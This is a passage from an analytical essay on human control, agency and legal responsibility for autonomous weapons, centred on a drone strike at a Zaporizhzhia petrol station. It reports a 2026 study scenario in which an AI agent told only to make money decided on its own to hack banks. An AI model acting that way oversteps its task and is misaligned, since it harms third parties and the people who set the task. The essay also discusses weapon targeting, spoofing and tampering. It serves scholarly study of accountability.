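The weapon's conduct must also be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be able to understand what the weapon can do and that others may fairly hold them accountable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this "tracing", but it is different from tracing a drone to its sender. Investigators could identify everyone who built and launched a drone and still find that none of them meets this condition.

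Even if everyone means well, the programmers of an autonomous weapon may know its software's weaknesses but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders may accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the software because they lack training. Then no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see as a responsibility gap.

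A person can meet the condition without being able to do anything at the moment of the strike. Drunk drivers may be unable to avoid a crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who cannot recall a drone may have to answer for launching it without checking whether anyone could recall it.

It is hard to decide which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon in an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants. If the people who sent the drone to the petrol station did not care who was standing there, it could have been under their control in this sense even though it ignored bystanders. But if they wanted to spare bystanders, the same drone running the same code failed to respond to one of their reasons. Investigators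 therefore cannot fully judge control from the wreckage without knowing something about what the senders wanted.

### Limits set before launch

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, argue that a person must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Nathan Wood (2026) thinks this requirement amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. It would rule out missile defences that have to react faster than people can, and perhaps ordinary weapons that release several warheads over an area. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that people who have set good enough rules do not also have to be in the firing loop.

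Wood's main example is a weapon that looks for tanks using radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. The commander can also set it to attack only when several sensors detect a tank, and switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where it may barely detect even a tank. If the weapon still hits a bulldozer, Wood thinks the commander was in control and took a risk. He compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting, knowing that civilians might be inside too.

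Wood also denies that a weapon has to respond to its user's moral reasons to be under the user's control. Suppose a colleague is coming to Wood's office and will fall ill if the room is cold, but the thermostat cools it anyway. Wood would say that the thermostat was under his control and that he forgot to change it. So if a weapon attacks despite a good reason not to, this may show that the user was careless without showing that the user had lost control.

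This is a reasonable reply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but it works for thermostats because a thermostat's owner knows almost exactly what it will do. Wood does require users to be competent and to know the weapon's limitations, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. He also assumes that everyone acts in good faith. That assumption may matter less than it seems, because a commander who used the same settings to kill civilians would be just as much in control.

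Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. It suggests that armed forces may have to make weapons work at human speed so that someone can intervene. In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute recommended a combination of controls on the weapon itself, on where people use it, and on how they supervise it. A commander who had all three would not have to choose between setting limits before launch and supervising the weapon afterwards. But an army that expects jamming may want an autonomous weapon because it cannot rely on being able to supervise it.

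### What a smaller search area achieves

In an invented case, a weapon searches ten square kilometres for a type of military truck. The area contains 50 civilian trucks that look similar, and for each of them there is a 2 per cent chance that the software mistakes it for the target. The chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false match is

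1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

If the commander restricts the search to one square kilometre with five such trucks, the chance becomes

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10, or 10 per cent.

The risk has fallen by more than four-fifths, which supports Wood's claim that people can exercise a lot of control before launch.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one truck does not make a mistake about another more likely. This assumption is often false. If all 50 trucks are the same model and stand in the same light, the software may get them all right or all wrong. In the extreme case, there is a 2 per cent chance that it mistakes every truck for a target and a 98 per cent chance that it mistakes none. The chance of at least one false match is then 2 per cent in both the large area and the small one. Reducing the area would not make a mistake less likely, although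 a swarm would have fewer trucks to attack by mistake.

The commander may also have the wrong error rate. Suppose the engineers measured the 2 per cent in summer, and the rate in snow is 20 per cent. If the errors are independent, even five trucks then give a 67 per cent chance of at least one false match, slightly higher than the chance with 50 trucks in summer. Traffic can also cancel the benefit of the limit, because if the search goes on for three hours and another 45 trucks drive into the square kilometre, the summer risk returns to 64 per cent.

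The ICRC requires the person who activates a weapon to assess in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. People cannot do this if they cannot understand, predict or explain what will trigger the weapon. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". It is particularly worried about software that changes through learning after an attack has begun, and about swarms that collectively behave in ways nobody programmed. A commander might know only the probabilities of what a swarm will do, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct an attack.

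The ICRC has held this view since at least 2018, when it wrote that it is not enough for people to have developed, deployed and activated a weapon, and that the particular attack must also stay closely connected to what the person who activated the weapon intended. *Autonomous weapons* explains that in 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons.

Wood uses a similar image to reach the opposite conclusion. He thinks someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it and is using it criminally. The disagreement is partly about words, since Wood and the ICRC would both condemn the shooter. But it matters when users could not have known that a weapon was unpredictable. They may have followed every instruction in the manual, so it would be odd to call them negligent, and Wood's own requirement of competence suggests that they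 were not in control either.

In July 2026 Wood conceded part of the ICRC's point. He and Andrew Rebera write that if nobody can see how a system reaches its results, users may not know what mistakes it could make or why, so it may be impossible to set limits that prevent those mistakes. They hope that soldiers with good character and practical judgement can make up for some of this. Such soldiers might well decide not to use an unfamiliar weapon. But good judgement would not help a soldier who has been told that a weapon's error rate is 2 per cent when it is really 20 per cent.

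Limits on place and range work even for a weapon that nobody understands. It cannot hit a civilian truck if none is within reach, and Wood is right that a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. Wood's argument is convincing for a closed military zone or an empty stretch of sea. In a city such as Zaporizhzhia, where civilians are close to almost anything a drone might select, the effectiveness of limits depends much more on how well people can predict the software.

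### People who approve what a machine proposes

A person who has to approve an attack may control very little of it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile that homes in on radars. A person had to make the final decision to launch, but E-International Relations argues that the operators lacked the information needed to doubt the system. A Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that the army had given its Patriots too much autonomy.

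Twenty years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had rightly doubted a computer warning of an American nuclear attack. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen. The Patriot operators apparently had no such independent reason to doubt their computer.

The best-known recent example of human approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets. It is not an autonomous weapon, since humans decide whether to attack. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew from a sample that the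 system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

The Israeli army rejected this account. According to Hindustan Times, it told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently.

If the figures are right, one officer working at that speed could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would catch a woman listed in error, but not a policeman or a man with the same name as a militant. The officers could therefore have prevented only a small part of the errors, however carefully they made this check.

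The figures come from people whom outsiders cannot question, and one officer's habits may not have been typical. Even if Lavender is a database, as the army says, an officer could approve names from it just as hastily. Approval records would be better evidence. If approvers looked at 1,000 names, of which 100 were wrong, and refused five, they caught at most 5 per cent of the errors. Records of how long they spent on each name and which files they opened would show whether they had any chance of catching the rest.

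Wood argues that systems that give officers recommendations can weaken human control more than autonomous weapons do. An officer has to think about where an autonomous weapon will go and what it might hit before sending it out, but can simply agree with a recommendation. Wood calls systems that encourage this "will-offloading", but he presents no data on how often people defer to them.

Experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine's judgement. In two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, more than 500 participants played drone operators. They briefly saw a series of pictures marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, then had to say which of the two one of the pictures showed when it reappeared without its symbol. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they could change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile.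 When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final ones only about half the time.

The participants had good reason to distrust their memories, because they had seen each picture for less than a second. They were also students and online volunteers, not trained soldiers. An officer with a full intelligence file might resist bad advice better, though perhaps not after looking at the file for only 20 seconds.

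Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied about 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with or without advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore increase over-reliance. But the researchers did not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways, such as being more confident or better educated.

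### Suppliers who can cut off a weapon or refuse to help build it

A company may be able to stop a weapon without knowing where it is going. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has never officially been on sale in Russia, but Russian troops used terminals that people had imported through third countries and registered to front men, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). By the end of 2025, the troops were attaching terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Ukraine had recovered long-range attack drones carrying terminals.

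SpaceX acted after a drone hit a train on 27 January 2026. According to DroneXL (2026), it introduced a speed limit on 31 January, which would affect a terminal on a flying drone but not one in a trench. TechSpot reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said on 1 February that the company's steps seemed to have worked. On 5 February SpaceX began to enforce a whitelist of approved terminals. OSW (2026) reported that the company had cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine and that Russian communications had got worse.

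So SpaceX had some control over Russian drone strikes, though it had not chosen the targets and probably could not have foreseen any particular attack. Acting sooner might have hurt Ukraine, whose forces had many more unverified terminals than the Russians (Meduza, 2026). In 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drones. Anyone judging SpaceX's part in a strike in January would need to know when it could first have told the two sides' terminals apart.

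The cut-off may have had only a temporary effect. A Ukrainian commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*. Hindustan Times reported that Russia came to rely more on networks of drones that pass signals to each other. Five months after the cut-off, Russia sent Molniyas to Zaporizhzhia with no control link at all, which left no connection for a company to cut off. The cut-off may not have caused this change, since jamming was already a good reason to do without a link and Russia had fielded the V2U earlier.

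Suppliers can also refuse certain uses in advance. Hindustan Times reports that when the Pentagon pressed AI companies in early 2026 to allow all lawful uses of their models, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not rule them out permanently. In late February, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court in March.

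A supplier that says no to a customer controls what happens to its own product, but the customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal would have made no difference to the drone at Zaporizhzhia. If Beskrestnov is right about the software these drones usually carry, this drone's software was based on a small recognition network that anyone can download and its developers cannot take back. Nvidia told the New York Times that it designs its modules for civilian use and does not sell them in Russia, though buyers can find them on resale markets. Once someone had fitted a module to the drone, Nvidia could not stop the drone or limit what it attacked.

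### Interference by an enemy

An enemy can take control of a weapon away from the crew that launched it without gaining much control itself. Jamming may leave the crew unable to call the weapon back, although it goes on searching within the limits they set. Spoofing can make those limits apply to the wrong place, so that a weapon set to search one empty square kilometre searches a suburb instead. The enemy may only have been trying to keep the weapon away from something else, in which case neither side wanted the result.

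Tampering gives an enemy more control. If someone secretly changes the list of objects a weapon may attack, the crew can launch it at the right time and place without knowing what it will attack. If enemy forces capture an intact drone and launch it themselves, they decide where and when it goes, but the original engineers still determined what its software can recognise. The answers to the four questions may then be people on opposite sides of the war.

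Interference does not automatically excuse the original senders. The ICRC expects users to consider possible tampering, spoofing and other countermeasures before they launch an autonomous weapon. On a front where both armies constantly jam radio signals, a commander could not reasonably rely on a link to stop a mistaken attack. A commander would have a much better excuse if a supplier had delivered secretly altered software.

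Examiners can check whether someone altered the software by comparing the code in the wreckage with the sender's copy. Even a small change will show up, but the sender has to provide a genuine copy, which an enemy is unlikely to do. The Zaporizhzhia module was not encrypted, so its captors could in principle have changed the files as well as read them. There is no sign that they did, but to rule it out, an outsider would need a copy made independently before Ukrainian officials began their work.

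## Deciding whether the machine itself acted

An investigator of the Zaporizhzhia strike might write that the drone "chose" the propane tanks. The published accounts don't include a log of the drone's last seconds, but even with one, the investigator could not settle whether "chose" is the right word. The software scored parts of an image and steered at one of them, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine that does this has acted.

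The disagreement affects whose conduct investigators have to judge. When someone hires a killer, both the client and the killer have acted, but when someone fires a shell, only the person who fired it has. An investigator who writes that the drone chose its target treats the drone a little like the hired killer, while one who writes that the operators attacked the station with a drone treats it like the shell.

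### What it takes to act for a reason

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is pumping poisoned water into a house. He can say that he is moving his arm to pump the water, and that he is pumping it to poison the people inside. A man who drops a cup because a bang startled him can also explain what happened, but his explanation gives only a cause, because he had no reason to drop the cup.

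An engineer could explain the drone's dive by pointing to a score above a threshold, which seems more like a bang that makes someone jump than a plan that guides a poisoner. The drone's inability to speak doesn't matter much, since Anscombe thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention it cannot express. The cat will wait, creep round a bush or give up when the bird flies off. A drone that corrects its dive as a tank moves across its camera image does something similar, though much more limited.

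Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause what they do. Someone who wants light, and believes that a switch will provide it, flips the switch. Davidson would not have said that the drone acts for a reason, even though its label "propane tank" might pass for a belief and its steering instructions for a desire. He thought that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be false, and a network that labels a white van as a propane tank does not understand that the label could be wrong. His standard is very demanding, though, and Anscombe's cat doesn't meet it either.

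Daniel Dennett proposed a much less demanding test. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. Nobody can follow every step inside a good chess program, but a player can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win.

If we assume that the drone wants to hit a propane tank and believes that a certain white cylinder is one, we correctly predict that it will dive at the cylinder. But we can make the same prediction without mentioning beliefs, by assuming that it steers toward the highest-scoring object on its list. Assuming that it has desires also leads to predictions that are probably false. Someone who wanted to burn fuel would prefer a full tank to an empty one and would ignore a life-size photograph of a tank, but the drone presumably would do neither. On Dennett's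 test, the drone has beliefs in about the same sense as a thermostat, and Dennett was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs.

Other philosophers test for agency by asking whether something can answer for its choices. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this test to language models, the systems behind chatbots. He argues that making a commitment requires taking part in a practice in which others can challenge it, ask for a justification and impose a penalty. He thinks people make a category mistake when they attribute agency to a machine because its output resembles theirs. A drone is much further from taking part in such a practice than a chatbot, which at least produces sentences that people can question.

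### The weapon as an instrument

If only people act, then whatever was done after the launch at Zaporizhzhia, the operators did. Davidson's work gives a good argument for this. Someone who flips a switch also turns on the light and may, without knowing it, alert a burglar outside. Davidson counted this as one action under several descriptions. "We never do more than move our bodies," he wrote in 1971, and the rest is up to nature. Similarly, the operators killed three people by launching a drone. The camera and the processor are part of the chain of causes between the launch and the deaths, as the wiring is between the switch and the light.

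Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, extends this to software that engineers have trained instead of writing rule by rule. He argues that the weapon still carries out its operator's will, because it can do only what its programming allows. Training adds steps between the people and the result, but it does not add another agent. On this view, an investigator should write, "The operators attacked the petrol station with a drone that software steered, most likely towards a propane tank." Saying that the drone "chose" its target would be acceptable only as a figure of speech, like saying that a car refused to start.

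The difficulty is that something determined which tank the drone would attack, and apparently no person did. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) points out that people who program a weapon to attack enemy tanks can hardly predict which one it will attack. By contrast, a person firing a rifle has already picked the target.

A defender of the instrument view could reply that dice can settle a question without choosing anything. If an arsonist rolls a die to decide which of six houses to burn, nobody would say that the die chose the house. This is a good reply, but the roll does not depend on what the houses look like, whereas the software responds to the shapes and colours in front of the camera. If the operators' plan depended on that response, an account of how the attack worked is incomplete without it.

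Bellaby's position also makes operators answer for results that they could neither control nor reasonably expect to predict. He accepts this awkward consequence and treats it as a reason against using such weapons. Others doubt that it is fair to blame the operators in such a case, which is the problem of the responsibility gap.

### An agent that nobody can blame

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to describe a kind of agent that need not have a mind. Such an agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its own state without an outside trigger, and be able to change the rules by which it responds. Floridi and Sanders compared artificial agents to rescue dogs. A dog that finds a child under rubble is the source of something good, and its handlers may reward or retrain it, but we do not think it is morally responsible.

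This approach lets an investigator say that the drone did something without suggesting that it should stand trial. The investigator could write, "The drone's software selected an object, most likely a propane tank, from those its camera detected." "Selected" describes a function, and examiners can check whether the software performed it. If they find that the software selected badly, an army could withdraw every drone running the same version, whether or not the crew had done anything wrong.

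It is less clear that the drone meets the third requirement. Engineers usually train a recognition network of the kind Beskrestnov described and then leave it fixed. If it behaves differently in August than in July, they have probably replaced it. Floridi and Sanders also accept that the answer depends on what an observer can see. They discuss a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. It seems to change its rules to someone who watches a series of games, but someone who can see the learning procedure finds that the procedure stays the same. An investigator with the drone's code is like the second observer, so by Floridi and Sanders's definition the drone might not be an agent.

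We could drop the third requirement and call anything that senses and selects an agent, but then we would learn very little from calling something an agent. Lundgren and Wood notice a similar problem with the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which also fits combat dogs and human soldiers. A soldier can explain an attack and stand trial for it, while a dog can do neither, and a landmine cannot even tell a bus from a lorry. An investigator who learns only that the drone belongs in the same category as all of these still has to answer the important questions about it.

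### People and machines acting together

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) that what a person or a machine can do depends on how they are connected, so we should not look for agency inside either one. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, apply a similar idea to war. They describe agency in these weapons as "drastically distributed" between humans and machines, and expect that people will be unable to follow decisive parts of it. They also argue that the weapons are more than tools, because using them can change what armies regard as an appropriate use of force.

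In Zaporizhzhia, the Russians may have sent these drones after propane tanks because software can easily recognise them. If so, the limits of the recognition software influenced what people decided to attack, and that decision determined what the software looked for. It would then be too simple to say that people picked the kind of target and the machine found one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people and machines influence each other in this way. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* reports a study of military cadets who played drone operators and had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of harming others. An AI system's advice swayed their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when they had its support. A record of only which cadet pressed the button would not have shown this influence.

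An investigator who accepts the distributed view would have to write a longer sentence, such as "The crew sent the drone to the station, other people had decided which objects it could attack, and the software matched one of those objects, most likely a propane tank." This sentence is the most informative of those so far because the reader learns from it who contributed what.

However, contributing to an event is different from acting. The drone's battery contributed to the attack, and so did the people who built a petrol station beside a block of flats. If we count every contribution as agency, we cannot tell who acted, and each participant has an excuse to blame the others. A company or an army can act as a group because its members accept ways of making decisions together, which the drone's software has not done.

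Suchman does not use her theory to excuse anyone. Sharkey and Suchman (2013) write in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* that a robot has no moral agency and cannot be accountable, and they want humans to answer for decisions to use force. One can think that agency is distributed and still hold only people responsible. But a critic could ask what "distributed agency" adds to a careful list of causes. It probably reminds us to look at how the causes affected one another, which is useful even to someone who thinks that only people act.

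### A machine with reasons of its own

In 2007, Robert Sparrow imagined a very different weapon, an aircraft that recognizes that enemy soldiers have laid down their arms and bombs them anyway. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants to frighten other soldiers, or it is avenging robots that the enemy destroyed. The aircraft's own reasons would explain the attack.

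The case for calling such a machine an agent in the full sense is that we regard people as agents because they can consider reasons and act on them, and it seems irrelevant that they are made of flesh. If a machine weighed the same considerations as a person, and would have spared the soldiers if guarding them had been easy, it would seem arbitrary to say that only its makers had acted.

Bellaby adds that real autonomy would require a machine to reflect on the aims it had been given and possibly disagree with them. He thinks this would make it too unpredictable to be useful to an army. He may be wrong, because armies already employ soldiers who can disagree, and expect them to refuse plainly criminal orders. Even if armies would not want such a weapon, it could still be an agent.

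Fenoglio's argument is a more serious obstacle. If answering for a choice requires a place among people who hold each other to account, no amount of intelligent behaviour can show that a machine qualifies. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a place. But it is hard to imagine a weapon having one, since we do not know how to punish a weapon or what it would mean for it to make amends.

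It is also hard in practice to tell real reasons from invented ones. Fenoglio cites research by Lindsey, who found that language models can report on their internal states to some extent, but highly unreliably. Suppose a future drone reports that it attacked a lorry because there was a gun beside it. An examiner could remove the gun from the recording and run the software again. If the drone attacks the lorry in 95 of 100 runs without the gun and 96 of 100 with it, the gun was hardly its reason. People sometimes give false explanations of their own behaviour too, so one false explanation would not prove that the drone had no reasons.

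If a drone could weigh one consideration against another, an investigator might be entitled to write that it chose the propane tanks because it judged that burning them would do the most damage. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia doesn't support that claim. A list of objects to attack is not a reason for attacking them, and the examiners have described nothing in the code that could weigh considerations.

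### How people judge a machine that kills

Most people who read an investigator's report may well have a view about whether a machine can do wrong, even if they have no theory of agency. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys of such views. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching it would risk a child's life, and cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack.

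About 28 per cent of participants were not comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and about half felt the same about the drone. (In the abstract, 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone, but in the full text 51 per cent denied that it was an agent.) Of those willing to judge, more than 80 per cent said that the pilot, the AI or the drone should launch the missile. Malle and colleagues therefore concluded that these participants applied the same norms to people and machines.

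That conclusion leaves out everyone who refused to judge the machine. If half the participants accepted the drone as something they could judge, and 80 per cent of those wanted it to launch, only about 40 per cent of the whole group held the drone to that norm. For the AI the figure would be about 58 per cent. Many more people refused to judge the drone than the AI, although both faced the same decision. Participants may have pictured the AI as a mind and the drone as a vehicle.

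Among participants who did judge the machines, the decision to launch or cancel the strike affected blame differently for the machines than for the pilot. Malle and colleagues think this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure in which it has superiors. A pilot who launches can say that superiors approved the strike, and a pilot who cancels may seem to have let them down.

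*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports an experiment based on Sparrow's example, with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. They read a story in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. About half read that the pilot was an experienced man called Woods, and the rest read that it was an AI system called EMEX2. Participants rated everyone's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

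Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, especially in Germany, where the difference was nearly twice as large as in the United States. But the average rating for EMEX2 was still above the midpoint of the scale in both countries, and in Japan it was not clearly different from the midpoint. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine than when he had sent Woods, though still less responsible than Woods himself. The average rating for the general and the pilot together was about the same in both versions. Participants seem to have moved some of the blame from the pilot to the general and left a good deal with the machine.

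This does not show that people would blame the drone at Zaporizhzhia. Participants read that EMEX2 was "fully capable of taking its own decisions", but philosophers dispute whether real weapons are. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may credit such machines with malice or recklessness. They also suggest that people may predict a machine's behaviour by treating it as if it had intentions, as Dennett describes, and then blame it without really believing that it has any.

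No one seems to have repeated the missile surveys exactly in 2025 or 2026, but there have been several related experiments. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed both human and machine agents more when they broke a norm than when they kept to it. In one of their studies, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw simulated drone flights under time pressure and also seemed to treat the AI as a moral agent.

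*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a result closer to the question about the propane tanks, though not about weapons. In its scenario, one agent told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack into banks. Participants put more of the blame on the hacker, whether it was the human or the AI. If people judge weapons the same way, they may blame the drone more than the crew once they hear that the crew gave it only a general task.

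Older findings conflict and evidently depend a great deal on the details of the story people are given. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes experiments in which people found it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. It also describes an experiment by Komatsu and colleagues that found no such difference. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by results and humans more by their intentions.

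Experiments on people's judgements could not settle whether a drone acts, even if they all agreed. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people give robots some blame for wrongdoing but care less about what happens to robots than about what happens to apple trees. A coherent theory may lie behind these judgements, but it seems more likely that people are applying habits they learned from dealing with each other.

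### What the word "chose" can hide

These habits are a reason to be careful with verbs. Sharkey and Suchman take the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then misled themselves about what the programs did. He suggested that they call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could still easily argue that it understood anything.

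Sharkey and Suchman's main example is a design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for a weapon with a sense of guilt. The guilt is a single number that goes up each time the weapon registers an ethical violation, which it needs human input to do. When the number passes a limit, the weapon stops firing. They compare this to a thermostat and note that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. A politician who is told that a robot can feel guilt might support buying it, but would probably ask more questions if the same robot were described as having a counter.

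The same criticism applies to "the drone chose the propane tanks". People decided to attack petrol stations, put propane tanks on the list and sent a drone that nobody could call back. Someone who reads only that the drone chose the tanks may not think of those people. Bellaby similarly complains that describing a strike as the AI's decision makes the machine seem responsible. The result about hacking banks suggests he is right to worry. Kneer and Christen's results are more mixed, because their participants blamed the general more for sending a machine than for sending a man.

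None of these experiments changed only the wording. To test its effect directly, researchers could give all participants the same facts about a strike, tell half of them that the drone "chose" its target and the other half that its software "matched" an object to one on a list, and compare how much each group blamed the crew.

Avoiding the word can also mislead. On Kramer's account, the software picked the exact target, so the operators may not have known what was next to it. If the investigator writes, "The operators attacked the propane tanks," most readers will assume that somebody looked at the tanks, decided to hit them and had a chance to notice the apartment building. That wording makes the attack seem better informed than it was, which could help an army that wants to appear precise.

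An investigator can acknowledge what the software did without excusing the people who sent it. Leveringhaus argues that people who launch such a weapon know it is likely to do things they have not foreseen, yet still impose that risk on everyone in the area. Their ignorance of the particular target is then part of the case against them, and an investigator who leaves it out of the report makes that case harder to see.

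Lundgren and Wood ask that a definition of autonomous weapons not prejudge later debates about them, and investigators could choose their verbs by the same standard. "Selected" is better than "chose" if the report explains that it means only that software matched an object and steered the weapon towards it. For Zaporizhzhia, an investigator could write: "Operators sent the drone to a petrol station. Its software, which people had set to attack objects including propane tanks, most likely selected one of the tanks there. There is no evidence that any person knew which one." People could accept this account whether they think the drone was an instrument or an agent.

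## Holding a state or a person responsible in law

Once investigators know who sent a drone and what its software did, lawyers can use the findings to bring a claim against a state or to prosecute a person. To succeed in a claim against a state, they have to show that the attack was the state's own conduct and broke a rule binding on that state. To convict a person, they have to prove what that person did and what he or she intended or knew. The weapon's autonomy makes little difference to the claim against the state, but it can make the prosecution very hard.

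### Whose conduct counts as the state's

A state can act only through people, so international law needs rules for deciding whose conduct counts as the state's. Lawyers usually start from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because of their general practice. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

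Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as its ministries, courts and armed forces. If a soldier on duty launches a drone, the state has launched it, whatever the soldier's rank. Under Article 7 this remains true if the soldier disobeys orders, as long as he is acting in his official capacity. A crew that attacked near housing despite orders not to would still make its state responsible.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that binds both Russia and Ukraine, may go further, because it makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" of members of its armed forces. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that some scholars extend this responsibility even to soldiers' private acts, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting for the state.

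Article 8 covers people outside the state's organs, such as a militia or a hired saboteur. Their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided that the United States was not responsible for the crimes of the contras, rebels it supported in Nicaragua. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that even financing and equipping fighters, selecting their targets and planning a whole operation were not enough. The United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which the crimes took place.

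Autonomous weapons could make this test easy to exploit. Suppose a government trains drone software to attack power stations and gives the drones to a militia, which chooses the day and the launch site. The government has largely determined what the drones will hit. But a court might well decide that the attacks were not the government's, because selecting targets was not enough in the Nicaragua case.

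The attempted attack at Leipzig could involve all three articles. If the suspected organiser is a GRU officer, Article 4 attributes his conduct to Russia, and Article 7 does so even if he exceeded his orders. If the man whose DNA was on the tin was a hired helper, Germany would have to show that he followed Russian instructions or acted under Russian control.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for somebody else's attack by adopting it afterwards. The ICJ held in 1980 that Iran had done this with the students' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, once Iran's leaders had approved the occupation and decided to continue it. A government that only praised an anonymous drone strike would probably not have adopted it.

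### The objection that only people can act for a state

Articles 4, 7 and 8 all refer to the conduct of organs, entities or persons. If software picked the target, a state might argue that no person's conduct led to the strike. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a state is responsible only if human conduct has a causal link to the breach, and she looks for that link in four kinds of system.

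An operator who directly controls the system provides the link. For an air-defence gun that fires automatically, she looks instead to whoever decided to deploy it and set its limits, because the gun's operator has too little time and information to provide that link. She does the same for software that recommends targets faster than anyone can check them. Only a future machine that had developed beyond human control might have too weak a link to any person. She suggests that even then one could treat the machine as an agent under the state's control, though she dislikes the implication that machines might have legal personality.

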